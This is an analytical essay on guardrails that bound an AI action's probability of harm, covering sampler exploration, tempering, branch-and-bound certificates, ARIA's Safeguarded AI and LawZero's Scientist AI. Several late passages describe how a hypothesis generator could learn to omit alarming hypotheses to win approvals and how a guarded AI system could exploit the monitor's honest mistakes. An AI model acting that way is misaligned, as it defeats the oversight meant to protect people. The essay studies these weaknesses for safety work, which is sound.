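If a sampler never produces a hypothesis, tilting the sampler towards harm won't make it appear, so something else has to propose it. In his 2024 essay, Bengio suggests drawing training hypotheses from a more exploratory generator as well as from the network itself. If that generator produces a plausible hypothesis to which the network assigns a low probability, training can measure the error and raise that probability.

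### Training on hypotheses from elsewhere

Researchers call this *off-policy* training. It suits GFlowNets because the training paths can come from any source that gives every path some probability, as *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (Sendera, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Off-policy training makes it much easier to notice a hypothesis that the network has nearly lost. When q(E) is 10^−6, E barely affects the average loss over the network's own samples, but it adds 0.85 to the average training loss if an exploratory generator makes E 1% of the training set.

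The simplest exploratory generator is the network itself with some random steps. Suppose each step has ten options and the program chooses at random 10% of the time. Each option that the network has abandoned then has about a 1% chance of being chosen, and a hypothesis that needs five such options turns up about once in ten billion draws. Random steps therefore mostly produce hypotheses close to those the network already produces.

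A *replay buffer* stores earlier samples so that training can reuse them, and *local search* is used to improve on them. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) removes the last few pieces of a finished object, lets the network rebuild it, and keeps the new version if its reward is higher. At the chemical plant, this could turn "jammed gauge" into "jammed gauge and blocked pipe". Sendera and colleagues instead refine samples with a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the target distribution. Distributions over programs and causal diagrams have no slope, but *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) adapts the combination of buffer and MCMC to discrete objects. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) fills the buffer before the sampler's training starts. Because networks can rely too heavily on what they learned first, it also restarts the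 network during training but keeps the buffer.

Replay can only reuse objects that have already been found, and local search works best near them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, try to reach more distant modes by training a second network, the teacher, to produce objects on which the first network has a high loss. The teacher's reward weights a squared error twenty times as heavily if the first network produces the object too rarely. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, keep their explorer away from everything the main sampler already produces often enough. If the main sampler has lost D and E but produces A, B and C often enough, the explorer should ideally produce D 80% of the time and E 20%. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) trains samplers one after another, each on the reward that the earlier ones left uncovered.

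Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) train up to 64 samplers at once in *Mixture of GFlowNets*. A classifier divides each object's reward among the samplers, so they specialize in different regions and tend to miss different modes. The shares add up to one, so combining the samplers in proportion to their learned totals recovers the original target if each has learned its part.

| Addition | Task | Result without it | Result with it |
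|---|---|---|---|
| Local search and buffer (Sendera and colleagues) | 25 clusters in two dimensions | Error of 0.422 in ln Z | Error of 0.004 |
| Local search (Kim, Yun and colleagues) | Molecules that bind to a protein | 706 modes | 5,228 modes |
| Local search (Kim, Yun and colleagues) | DNA sequences of length 8 | 320 modes | 316 modes |
| Teacher (Kim, Choi and colleagues) | Four-dimensional grid | 17 modes | 247 modes |
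| Classifier and exchange of samples, 64 samplers (Younis and colleagues) | Wheat genotypes | 31% of optima | 39% of optima |

The result in the first row corresponds to close to complete coverage. Missing a third of the total probability would give an error of about 0.4 in ln Z, and missing 0.4% would give an error of 0.004. Without random exploration or local search, the error was 1.071, which corresponds to missing about two thirds.

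The last two rows are less reassuring. The grid (32^4 points) and the wheat task (2^20 genotypes) each have 1,048,576 objects, few enough for a program to check one by one. The grid's reward formula gives 1,296 points the top reward, and the teacher's student found only about a fifth of them. The wheat samplers made 262 million draws, 250 times the number of genotypes, and the best group still missed 61% of the optima. One reason may be that the optima have unequal rewards, so samplers that follow the rewards visit some of them much less often.

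Younis and colleagues also report that adding samplers didn't help on a grid with a few small, distant modes, because the samplers struggled to reach any mode at all. A guardrail that needs to find one unusual hypothesis may have the same problem. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) make the more general point in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that training can't enforce balance in a region it never visits.

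Exploration also uses some of a network's capacity. Sendera and colleagues got the best results by slowly reducing the random noise over training, so that the network could eventually concentrate on likely paths. The network could then lose a rare hypothesis it had already found. A guardrail needs to find each plausible hypothesis only once, so it can guard against this loss by saving each one to a permanent list.

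It is less clear how well these methods work when the target depends on an input, as a harm-tilted target depends on the proposed action. Sendera and colleagues studied one such task, inferring the hidden variables behind images of handwritten digits. Trajectory balance with exploration did worse than a simpler method, and adding local search alone wasn't enough to match it. They suspect the problem was learning a separate total, Z, for each input.

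### Searching at different temperatures

Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at "a low or annealed temperature" to find a cautious theory efficiently. At temperature T, a sampler draws each hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/T. Setting T = 1 gives the original distribution. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal, and lower ones concentrate them on the hypotheses with the most weight.

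Temperature also affects how easily an MCMC chain moves. If a proposed step would multiply the weight by r < 1, the chain accepts it with probability r^(1/T), assuming the reverse step is equally likely to be proposed. The table uses the posterior weights from the five-row example. The last column is for a case where the only path from one cluster of hypotheses to another goes through a hypothesis with a millionth of the weight.

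| Temperature | Share of draws that are A | Share of draws that are E | Chance of accepting the step into the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.02% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 41% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 27% | 13% | 1 in 10 |

*Simulated annealing* starts at a high temperature, so that the chain can cross gaps between clusters of hypotheses, and cools gradually, so that it settles on a hypothesis with a large weight. If it cools too early, the chain can get stuck. Suppose the weight is posterior times predicted harm, and the chain is in a cluster of hypotheses that predict mild harm, while the best hypothesis is in another cluster and has twice the weight of the current one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the ratio of their probabilities from 2:1 to 4:1, but makes the step towards the best hypothesis a million times less likely. The chain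 then stays in the mild cluster, and its output looks the same as if it had found the best hypothesis.

A classical theorem guarantees that the chain will find the best hypothesis if the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/ln(k) after k steps. With a gap this deep, such a schedule takes about a trillion steps to reach a temperature of 0.5. Practical schedules cool much faster and lack the guarantee.

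*Parallel tempering* avoids committing to one cluster by running chains at several temperatures and sometimes swapping their hypotheses. If a hot chain holds a hypothesis with weight w₂ and a cold one holds a hypothesis with weight w₁, they swap with probability

min(1, (w₂ ÷ w₁)^(1/T_cold − 1/T_hot))

A better find in the hot chain therefore always passes to the cold one, and the hot chain keeps exploring.

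Separated modes are the main reason for using such methods. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), which introduced GFlowNets, compared them with MCMC on grids with modes near the corners. As the reward between the corners fell, MCMC had trouble reaching all the modes, while the GFlowNet found them all. A GFlowNet builds each object from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross the low-reward region between modes, though it still has to discover the other modes during training.

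A *temperature-conditioned sampler* is a network that takes the temperature as an input. An operator could sample from it at a high temperature to find unusual hypotheses and at a low temperature to find those with the most weight, without training two networks. It can still miss a hypothesis at every temperature if its training never reached that hypothesis.

A higher temperature can help in searching the plausible set. In the table, E's share rises from 1% to 5% at T = 2. But heating also favors far-fetched hypotheses, and there may be a great many of them. If we add a million hypotheses with a posterior of 10^−10 each, they have only 0.01% of the posterior in total, but at T = 2 they take 84% of the draws and E's share falls to 0.8%, below the 1% it gets without heating. When the hypotheses are computer programs, nearly every string is a poor explanation, so a hot chain could spend almost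 all its time on poor explanations.

### More computation for high-stakes queries

An operator can also search longer when more is at stake. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program that refined its network's initial estimates by exploring many continuations. A guardrail could similarly keep drawing hypotheses, or even keep training its network, before approving a risky action.

With a perfect sampler, ten times as many draws can find hypotheses about ten times as rare. But if an imperfect sampler gives E a probability of 10^−10, a million draws will almost certainly miss it, just as a thousand would, so the extra time is better spent on a different generator.

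The operator also needs a way to recognize high-stakes queries. If the guardrail searches longer only when its first estimate of harm is high, it will stop early on the actions whose danger that estimate missed. A safer test would use features that don't depend on the search, such as whether an action is irreversible or how many people it could affect.

### Theories that people have written down

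Bengio argues that a network trained on every written theory would miss only theories that people also miss. The argument depends on the system being able to translate human theories into its internal language and its own hypotheses into ordinary words. He proposes training it to convert each hypothesis to natural language and back with as little error as possible. The data would then rule out the human theories that don't fit. If any person could have predicted harm from a plausible published theory, the system should be able to as well.

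The argument is attractive because an operator could check part of it by planting published theories as hypotheses. But this works only if the translation and the score are right.

A written theory is rarely complete enough to give a probability for the data. "Pressure gauges sometimes jam" doesn't specify how often they jam or how much a jammed gauge's reading flickers, so the translation has to supply these details. Suppose it gets the flicker slightly wrong, making each reading 0.1% less probable than it should be. At one reading every five minutes, a month has 8,640 readings, so the likelihood falls to 0.999^8,640, or about 0.02%, of its correct value. In the valve example, that reduces the jammed gauge's posterior from 3% to about five in a million, so the system would discard the theory because of a small translation error.

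Translating the hypothesis into natural language and back might not reveal the mistake, because it could come back as "the gauge has jammed" even though the internal version has the wrong flicker.

Another problem is that the prior heavily penalizes explanations with several causes, which accidents often have. Referring to one published theory takes about 30 bits, so an explanation involving a jammed gauge, a blocked pipe and a worn seal needs three references, or 90 bits. If an explanation with one reference fits the data equally well, the three-part explanation gets only about 10^−18 as much weight. A plant engineer might think of the three-part explanation at once, but it would fall below any practical plausibility cut.

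The system can also be too cautious, because data can't eliminate a false theory that predicts disaster only in situations nobody has observed. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the system.

### Stories that leave things out

Bengio and colleagues expect a full theory of the data to be too large for efficient calculation, and they propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious "stories" people tell about what could go wrong. For example, a person worried about opening the valve can reason that "the gauge has jammed, so the pressure may be high" without describing the whole plant. Such bounds might also remove the need for a single hypothesis that models everything correctly.

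The existing theorems don't provide this, because they compare complete hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to the data and to harm. A story corresponds to a group of complete hypotheses that agree on some points and differ on others. The story's posterior is the sum of their posteriors, and its predicted harm is the weighted average of theirs.

Part of the theory carries over to groups of hypotheses. A group that contains the true hypothesis has at least as much weight as that hypothesis, so it stays above the plausibility cut whenever the true hypothesis does. But the group's predicted harm is an average, which can be too low. A story that covers D and E has a weight of 0.05 and a predicted harm of 0.42, while the real risk is 0.90 if E is true. For a vaguer story that covers A and E, the predicted harm is only about 0.025.

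A bound based on stories would be sound if each story's reported harm were at least as high as the harm predicted by any hypothesis it covers, and the stories together covered all the plausible hypotheses. A story could meet the first condition by including every detail that affects harm. If it leaves some out, the guardrail has to search for the most dangerous way to complete the story, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Calculating a story's weight is also hard, because it requires summing over all the story's completions.

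### Checking a proposal without trusting its source

Exploratory networks, hot chains and human archives can all propose hypotheses. These sources don't have to be reliable, because the guardrail can score each hypothesis separately by multiplying its prior, likelihood and predicted harm, and a bad proposal gets a low score.

The score leaves out the total in Bayes' rule, which nobody can calculate. Fortunately, the plausible set in Proposition 4.5 doesn't need it. Write w(τ) = P(τ) · P(D|τ) for a hypothesis's unscaled weight, and rank the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest. The paper's rule keeps the hypothesis in position n if

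w(τₙ) ≥ α · [w(τ₁) + w(τ₂) + … + w(τₙ)]

Each posterior is a weight w divided by the same total, so the total cancels from both sides and only the ratios of weights matter. The simpler rule, which keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α, depends on the total.

In practice, the guardrail can add up only the weights of hypotheses that a generator has proposed. If the generator has missed hypotheses that are more likely, the sum on the right is too small and the test is easier to pass. The table shows this effect in the five-row example with α = 0.02.

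| Hypotheses proposed | Hypotheses kept | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D | 0.30 |
| C, D, E | C, D, E | 0.90 |
| A, B, C, E | A, B, C | 0.05 |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.05 |

Overlooking A and B lets E into the set and makes the guardrail too cautious. Finding A and B later would lower the bound from 0.90 to 0.30. Overlooking D is dangerous because the extra leniency applies only to proposed hypotheses, so it doesn't apply to D.

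If the true hypothesis is among the proposals, the guarantee still holds, even if the generators miss other hypotheses. When α is below δ·P(τ*), the true hypothesis has at least a fraction α of the total weight of all hypotheses, with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights of the proposed hypotheses can't add up to more than that total, so the true hypothesis passes the test and the bound is at least as high as its predicted harm. The generators therefore only need to propose the true hypothesis, or another one in the set that predicts at least as much harm, and don't have to reproduce the posterior.

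The program must count each hypothesis only once. If a generator submitted A five times and the program added A's weight each time, D's share would fall from about 4% to 1.2%, and D would drop out of the set.

LawZero's current design has a similar division of labour. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a *generator* that proposes hypotheses and causal explanations, and an *estimator* that gives probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator can evaluate them impartially. The paper compares this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

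The comparison works well for alarming hypotheses. If a generator proposes that the gauge has jammed, the guardrail can check the proposal against the log. But a generator can also do harm by omitting hypotheses. If it was trained alongside an agent that benefits from approvals, it might learn to propose only mild hypotheses, all of which would pass an accurate check. Pooling proposals from several generators, including one rewarded for raising the bound, would make such omissions harder but wouldn't rule them out.

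The check also depends on the estimator, which in LawZero's design is a neural network that approximates probabilities. A generator might propose the jammed-gauge hypothesis on its first attempt, but if the estimator mistakenly gives it a probability of one in a million, the guardrail will treat it as implausible and let the valve open.

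## Upper bounds that do not depend on finding the hypothesis

A search for alarming hypotheses approaches the worst case from below, so stopping it early can make an action look safer than it is. Other methods start from a guaranteed upper bound and lower it. Stopping these early makes the guardrail block more than it needs to, which is usually the better mistake. However, it is hard to lower the bound enough for the guardrail to let anything through.

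### Splitting the space of hypotheses

*Branch and bound* can prove, without examining every member of a large set, that none exceeds a threshold. Suppose the chemical plant has 20 components, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A hypothesis τ specifies which components are faulty, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 hypotheses. The aim is to prove that P(τ|D) · h(τ,x) is not above 0.001 for any of them.

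Each additional fault makes a hypothesis 99 times less probable before any data. Suppose the engineers can also show that no combination of faults makes the month's log more than five times as probable as it would be with no faults. The denominator in Bayes' rule is at least as large as the no-fault hypothesis's term, so a hypothesis with k faults has a posterior of at most 5 ÷ 99^k. Predicted harm can't exceed 1, so the product of posterior and harm is also at most 5 ÷ 99^k.

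| Faults | Hypotheses | Upper limit on the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.00051 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.0000052 |
| 4 or more | 1,047,225 | 0.00000005 |

The program can immediately discard every hypothesis with two or more faults. It then splits the 20 single faults into groups. Suppose 15 of them leave the relief pipe open, and a calculation shows the probability of harm is then at most 1%. Their products are at most 0.051 × 0.01, or about 0.0005, so the program discards all 15 together. It calculates the product separately for each of the other six hypotheses, which are the five remaining single faults and no fault.

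If one of the six has a product above 0.001, the program has found an alarming hypothesis and the guardrail blocks the action. If none does, the list of groups and their limits is a *certificate*. A second program can check that the groups cover the whole space and that each limit is correct, without knowing how the first program chose the splits. If time runs out before the search finishes, the highest limit among the groups is still a valid upper bound.

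A threshold of 0.001 is too high for a useful guarantee, though. Under Proposition 4.3, the threshold has to be C·δ·P(τ*). With C at 0.1 and δ at 5%, a threshold of 0.001 covers the true hypothesis only if its prior is at least 0.2, and only the hypothesis that nothing is faulty has a prior that high. Covering every hypothesis with up to two faults requires a threshold of about 4 × 10^−7. The program then has to handle all 1,351 hypotheses with three faults or fewer, which is still only 0.13% of the list.

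The plausible set is slightly easier to certify than the product. The program can discard a group of hypotheses if every posterior in it is below α or every predicted harm in it is below C. If a group's upper bounds on posterior and harm multiply to less than C·α, at least one of these conditions holds, so the plausible set never needs a finer split than the product does.

This example depends on knowing how well a whole group of hypotheses could fit the data. Engineers may know this for a list of faults, but not for arbitrary computer programs. Suppose the best known explanation takes 100 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 2^−5000, so its weight is 2^−5100. A 5,000-bit program might predict the data perfectly, perhaps by storing it, and would then outweigh it. Length alone rules out only programs of more than 5,100 bits, and there are over 10^1,535 shorter ones. A certificate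 would need some other argument about what large families of programs can't do. Since even approximating the largest product is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, no method is likely to find such arguments quickly in every case.

### Certificates and the Safeguarded AI programme

In his 2024 essay, Bengio calls this kind of proof "even better" than sampling. He suggests that a neural network could construct "a branch-and-bound certificate of the maximum probability of harm", and says his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore the approach.

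Dalrymple's work became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme changed course because AI models had improved faster than he expected. He cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for the programme, because he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without that team's work.

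According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical advisor. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports moving £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed rolling funding for cybersecurity.

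Certificates remain central to the programme. Ammann lists branch and bound among the established kinds. One of her examples of a safety requirement is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Her list also includes certificates that use a *supermartingale*, a score that never rises on average as the system runs. Suppose engineers find such a score for the plant, and it is never negative and is at least 1 in every dangerous state. If the score starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most 1%, and the engineers can show this without finding a path that leads to danger. Proposition 4.2 uses the same reasoning to show that the true hypothesis seldom loses most of its weight.

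Finding such a score can be very difficult, but checking it is much easier. Ammann therefore wants AI to search for certificates while a small, trusted checker verifies them. This is a sensible division of labour. Unlike a generator of hypotheses, a generator of certificates can't cause harm by leaving out a dangerous case, because the proof would then be incomplete and the checker would reject it.

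But the checker can only verify a claim about the model it has. ARIA describes its certificates as showing that a controller combined with a world model meets a specification. If the world model leaves out the possibility that a gauge jams, a correct proof can still support opening the valve. Ammann's thesis includes two partial remedies. The modelling language should represent uncertainty even where nobody can assign probabilities, and a monitor should check whether new observations fit the model. The monitor could detect many errors in the model, but not a gauge that has jammed at a normal reading, because its readings still fit the model.

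### A tested analogue

Researchers who verify neural networks already combine searches with upper bounds. They might want to prove a rule, such as that no small change to a photograph makes a classifier mislabel it, or that a controller never gives a particular command in a given situation. An *attack* searches for an input that makes the network break the rule. A *relaxation* replaces the network with a simpler description that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxed version can't break the rule, neither can the network.

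Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. The first unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so its maximum output is 1. An attack that tries x = 0.6 shows that the maximum is at least 0.6. A simple relaxation bounds each unit's output separately between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is too high because the two units are never active at the same time. If a program splits the input range at zero, one unit is always inactive in each half, and the upper bound falls to exactly 1.

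In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units of the kind in this example. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Each unit can be active or inactive, so splitting on every unit could require 2^300 cases, although good relaxations eliminate most of them early. Later tools that run branch and bound on graphics processors can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for small changes to a single image. Large language models are thousands of times larger, and the properties that matter for them are harder to define. Ammann warns that a direct proof may be intractable even for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable.

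A guardrail could block an action if a search finds a plausible hypothesis with predicted harm above the threshold C, and approve it if an upper bound on the harm predicted by any plausible hypothesis is below C. If C lies between the search result and the upper bound, the operator knows that the question is still open, which a search alone would not show. The guardrail can then run more computation or block the action.

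The analogy is imperfect because a verifier has the complete network and a simple set of inputs, such as every image within a certain distance of a photograph, whereas a guardrail has to cover all plausible accounts of the world. If a neural network estimates the plausibility of those accounts, a proof about that network does not establish whether its estimates match the posterior.

### Adding up the products

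A much simpler upper bound requires no splitting. The posterior average harm, h̄(x), is the sum of all the products, so it can take the place of the largest product in Proposition 4.3. With probability at least 1 − δ,

h(τ*,x) ≤ h̄(x) ÷ [δ · P(τ*)]

This limit is looser, but it doesn't require finding the largest product. An operator who already has a good estimate of the average only has to compare it with a much lower threshold. If C is 0.1 and δ·P(τ*) is 0.005, the average must be below 0.0005. The average in the five-row example is 0.037, so the guardrail would block the action.

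With a perfect posterior sampler, an operator could confirm that the average is low enough without finding any alarming hypothesis. The program draws a hypothesis, simulates the action once under it, and records whether harm occurs. Each trial produces harm with a probability equal to the average, so if 6,000 trials produce no harm, the average is below 0.0005 with 95% confidence. This bound is only as reliable as the sampler. If the sampler never draws a hypothesis that has a weight of 0.001 and predicts certain harm, every trial can still come out harmless, even though that hypothesis alone puts the average above the limit.

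The bound can also be too strict to use. In Bengio and colleagues' exploding-bandit experiment, each of the 1,024 hidden strings has the same prior. With δ at 5% and C at 0.1, the average would have to be below about 0.000005. The machine explodes when a payout reaches roughly 4, and payouts vary enough that even an arm with an average payout of zero would explode on about 0.002% of pulls, which is four times the limit. The guardrail would therefore block every arm. The averaging guardrail in the experiment compared the average directly with C, which avoided this problem but didn't provide the bound's guarantee.

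Raising each product to a power k, adding the results and taking the kth root gives a tighter upper bound on the largest product. The bound approaches the largest product as k grows. The table uses the five-row example, where D has the largest product and predicts a harm of 0.30. The third column assumes that δ·P(τ*) is 0.04. The last column leaves D out of the sum, as an incomplete search might.

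| Power k | Result | Bound on the true harm | Result without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 0.037 | 0.93 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.44 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Largest product | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.009 |

Squaring halves the bound, but the last column shows a disadvantage of higher powers. D's own product is 0.012, so any result below that is too low. With k at 1 or 2, the other four hypotheses still give a high enough result if the search misses D. With k at 4 or more they don't, because the sum then depends almost entirely on the hypothesis with the largest product. Estimating the sum therefore becomes as hard as finding that hypothesis. The slack in the average can make up for a missed hypothesis, but only if the remaining ones happen to predict enough harm.

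### Which way the estimates err

The sums are upper bounds only if a program can calculate them exactly, but when there are too many hypotheses to list, it has to estimate them. Importance sampling gives estimates that are correct on average but usually too low. Suppose a sampler produces E once in 10,000 draws and handles the other hypotheses well. In 99% of runs of 100 draws, E doesn't appear and the estimate of the average harm is about 0.028. In the other 1%, E appears with a huge weight and the estimate jumps to about 0.93. The average across runs is the correct value, 0.037, but an operator who runs it once will almost certainly get the lower figure.

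This imbalance applies to any estimate that is never negative and is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, but there is no similar limit on how often it can be far too low. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a *lower* bound on the true value that holds at least 95% of the time.

A lower bound is enough for the total in Bayes' rule, because underestimating that total makes every hypothesis look more plausible than it is, and so makes the guardrail more cautious. The branch-and-bound example relied on this when it replaced the total with a single term. However, it is dangerous to underestimate the sum that includes predicted harm.

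*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) presents a method that also gives an estimate from above. Its simplest form requires exact draws from the harm-tilted distribution, in which each hypothesis's probability is proportional to its product. For each draw τ, the program divides q(τ), the probability that the imperfect sampler produces τ, by τ's product. The average of these ratios is 1 divided by the sum of all the products, provided that the sampler never produces a hypothesis whose product is zero.

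Suppose the imperfect sampler never produces D but produces the other four hypotheses in proportion to their products. Ordinary importance sampling gives 0.025 on every draw, so the estimate looks perfectly precise. In the reverse direction, about 68% of exact draws are A, B, C or E, each with a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.025, or 40. The other 32% are D, with a ratio of zero. The ratios average 27, and 1 ÷ 27 is the correct sum, 0.037. The difference between 0.025 and 0.037 shows that the sampler is missing something. Ten exact draws have only a 2% chance of not including D.

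In larger problems, a single comparison like this is too noisy to be useful, so Grosse and colleagues connect the prior to the posterior through a long series of intermediate distributions. A forward run, which starts with a draw from the prior and moves step by step to the posterior, tends to underestimate the total, while a reverse run, which starts with an exact posterior draw and moves back to the prior, tends to overestimate it. Adding intermediate steps brings the two estimates together, so the gap between them is a rough measure of their accuracy.

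Markov's inequality also gives an upper bound with a known confidence from reverse runs. A single reverse estimate has at most a 50% chance of being less than half the true total. If five independent runs all start from exact draws, doubling the largest estimate gives an upper bound on the true total with a probability of at least 96%.

The method needs an exact draw, which is the obstacle to using it. Simulated data provide one with no extra computation, because the hypothesis that generated a log is an exact posterior draw for that log. To get an exact draw from the harm-tilted distribution, the program also simulates the action and keeps only the runs that end in harm. Researchers can therefore use the method to measure how well a sampler works on simulated cases. But nobody knows which hypothesis produced the plant's real log. An operator could substitute the result of a long MCMC run,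 but if the run never reached D, both estimates would agree on a value near 0.025.

### Using the average itself

LawZero's 2026 design avoids both the search and the scaling factor. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.5.

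| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 | Release |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Release |

This rule can be more sensitive to unlikely hypotheses than a fixed limit on the average. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer. If the system releases it, one hypothesis predicts a 90% probability of harm and all the others predict 0.1%. With a trigger of 0.5, the system withholds the answer if the pessimistic hypothesis has a posterior above about 0.07%. With a fixed limit of 5% on the average, that posterior would have to be more than 5%.

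But the rule is lenient when the risk is already high. In the last row, it allows an answer that adds ten percentage points to the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that their measure assumes withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and that a guardrail that judges actions needs a safe default action instead. At the chemical plant, leaving the valve shut would be a poor default if the relief pipe were blocked.

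Small increases can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds would each stay below a trigger of 0.5, but if their effects add up, they raise a 1% probability of harm to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk over a whole deployment below a set limit. They say that designers must check or assume this for each kind of harm, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

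The predictor only approximates the posterior, so the design also needs error margins. Claim 4.18 in the safety case is that if the predictor's estimate is within ε of the posterior, and lies inside an interval by more than ε at each end, then the posterior lies inside the interval too. For example, if ε is 0.2 percentage points, a guardrail would need an estimate below 0.8% to ensure that the posterior probability of harm is below 1%.

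The claim relies on a statement like "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" being either true or false once the data and the prior are fixed, even if nobody can calculate the answer. An operator can therefore ask the predictor how likely the statement is to be true. An answer of 70% would mean that the predictor hasn't done enough computation to be sure, and the guardrail could require 99%. This is an attractive way to express doubt, but the same network estimates both the probability of harm and the probability that the statement is true. If it has lost the hypothesis that the gauge is jammed, it may be wrongly confident about both.

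Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work, so the design doesn't yet supply a value for ε. In the example with the 0.1% background risk, even a margin of 0.1 percentage points would be too coarse, because the trigger responds to an increase of 0.065 points. Using the predictor's average in the scaled bound would require just as much accuracy. If the average must be below 0.0005, a predictor with an ε of 0.0005 or more could never show that an action passes.

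The margin also doesn't hold for every query. Bengio and colleagues count a prediction as overconfident at level ρ if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the posterior is more than ρ from that end. With ρ at 2%, this includes an estimate of 0.5% when the posterior is 3%. They guarantee only that such queries become rare with training, and Remark 4.15 compares the exceptions to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. If one query in 10,000 is overconfident, a million queries include about 100 such errors, with nothing to show which predictions are wrong.

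The safety case's appendix on intractable inference recommends conservative thresholds and margins to limit the dangers the guardrail misses, and says the system should prefer to abstain when uncertainty is large. Abstention works if the predictor's uncertainty rises when it is wrong. Uncertainty will probably rise for a question unlike anything in the training data, if training has made the predictor cautious. But a predictor that has lost hypothesis E reports an average of 0.028 instead of 0.037, and nothing makes it report more uncertainty.

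There are still good reasons to prefer the design. It needs two probability estimates for each answer instead of a new search, and a single far-fetched hypothesis can't block everything. It also needs no plausibility cutoff, the choice of which could make a guardrail far too permissive or far too restrictive in the bandit experiment. Alarming interpretations of the evidence still raise the estimate in proportion to their plausibility. LawZero's main concern is a predictor with hidden goals, and for that concern the accuracy of each answer matters less than whether the errors are coordinated.

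In exchange, the design gives up the upper bound on the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee relative to the posterior, and they treat as a separate question whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant dangers. In the five-row example, if E is true, the real risk is 90%, but even a perfect predictor reports 3.7%. The system may well withhold the answer, but only because 3.7% is high compared with the background risk. If E's posterior probability were one in a million, even a perfect predictor's estimate would give no reason to withhold the answer.

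The safety case excludes honest mistakes, those caused by too little data or computation. This exclusion matters most when the predictor guards another AI system, because the predictor then has to withstand queries which that system has chosen, possibly after learning where the predictor makes honest mistakes. LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper. That may turn out to be right, but it is a stronger claim than the paper supports.
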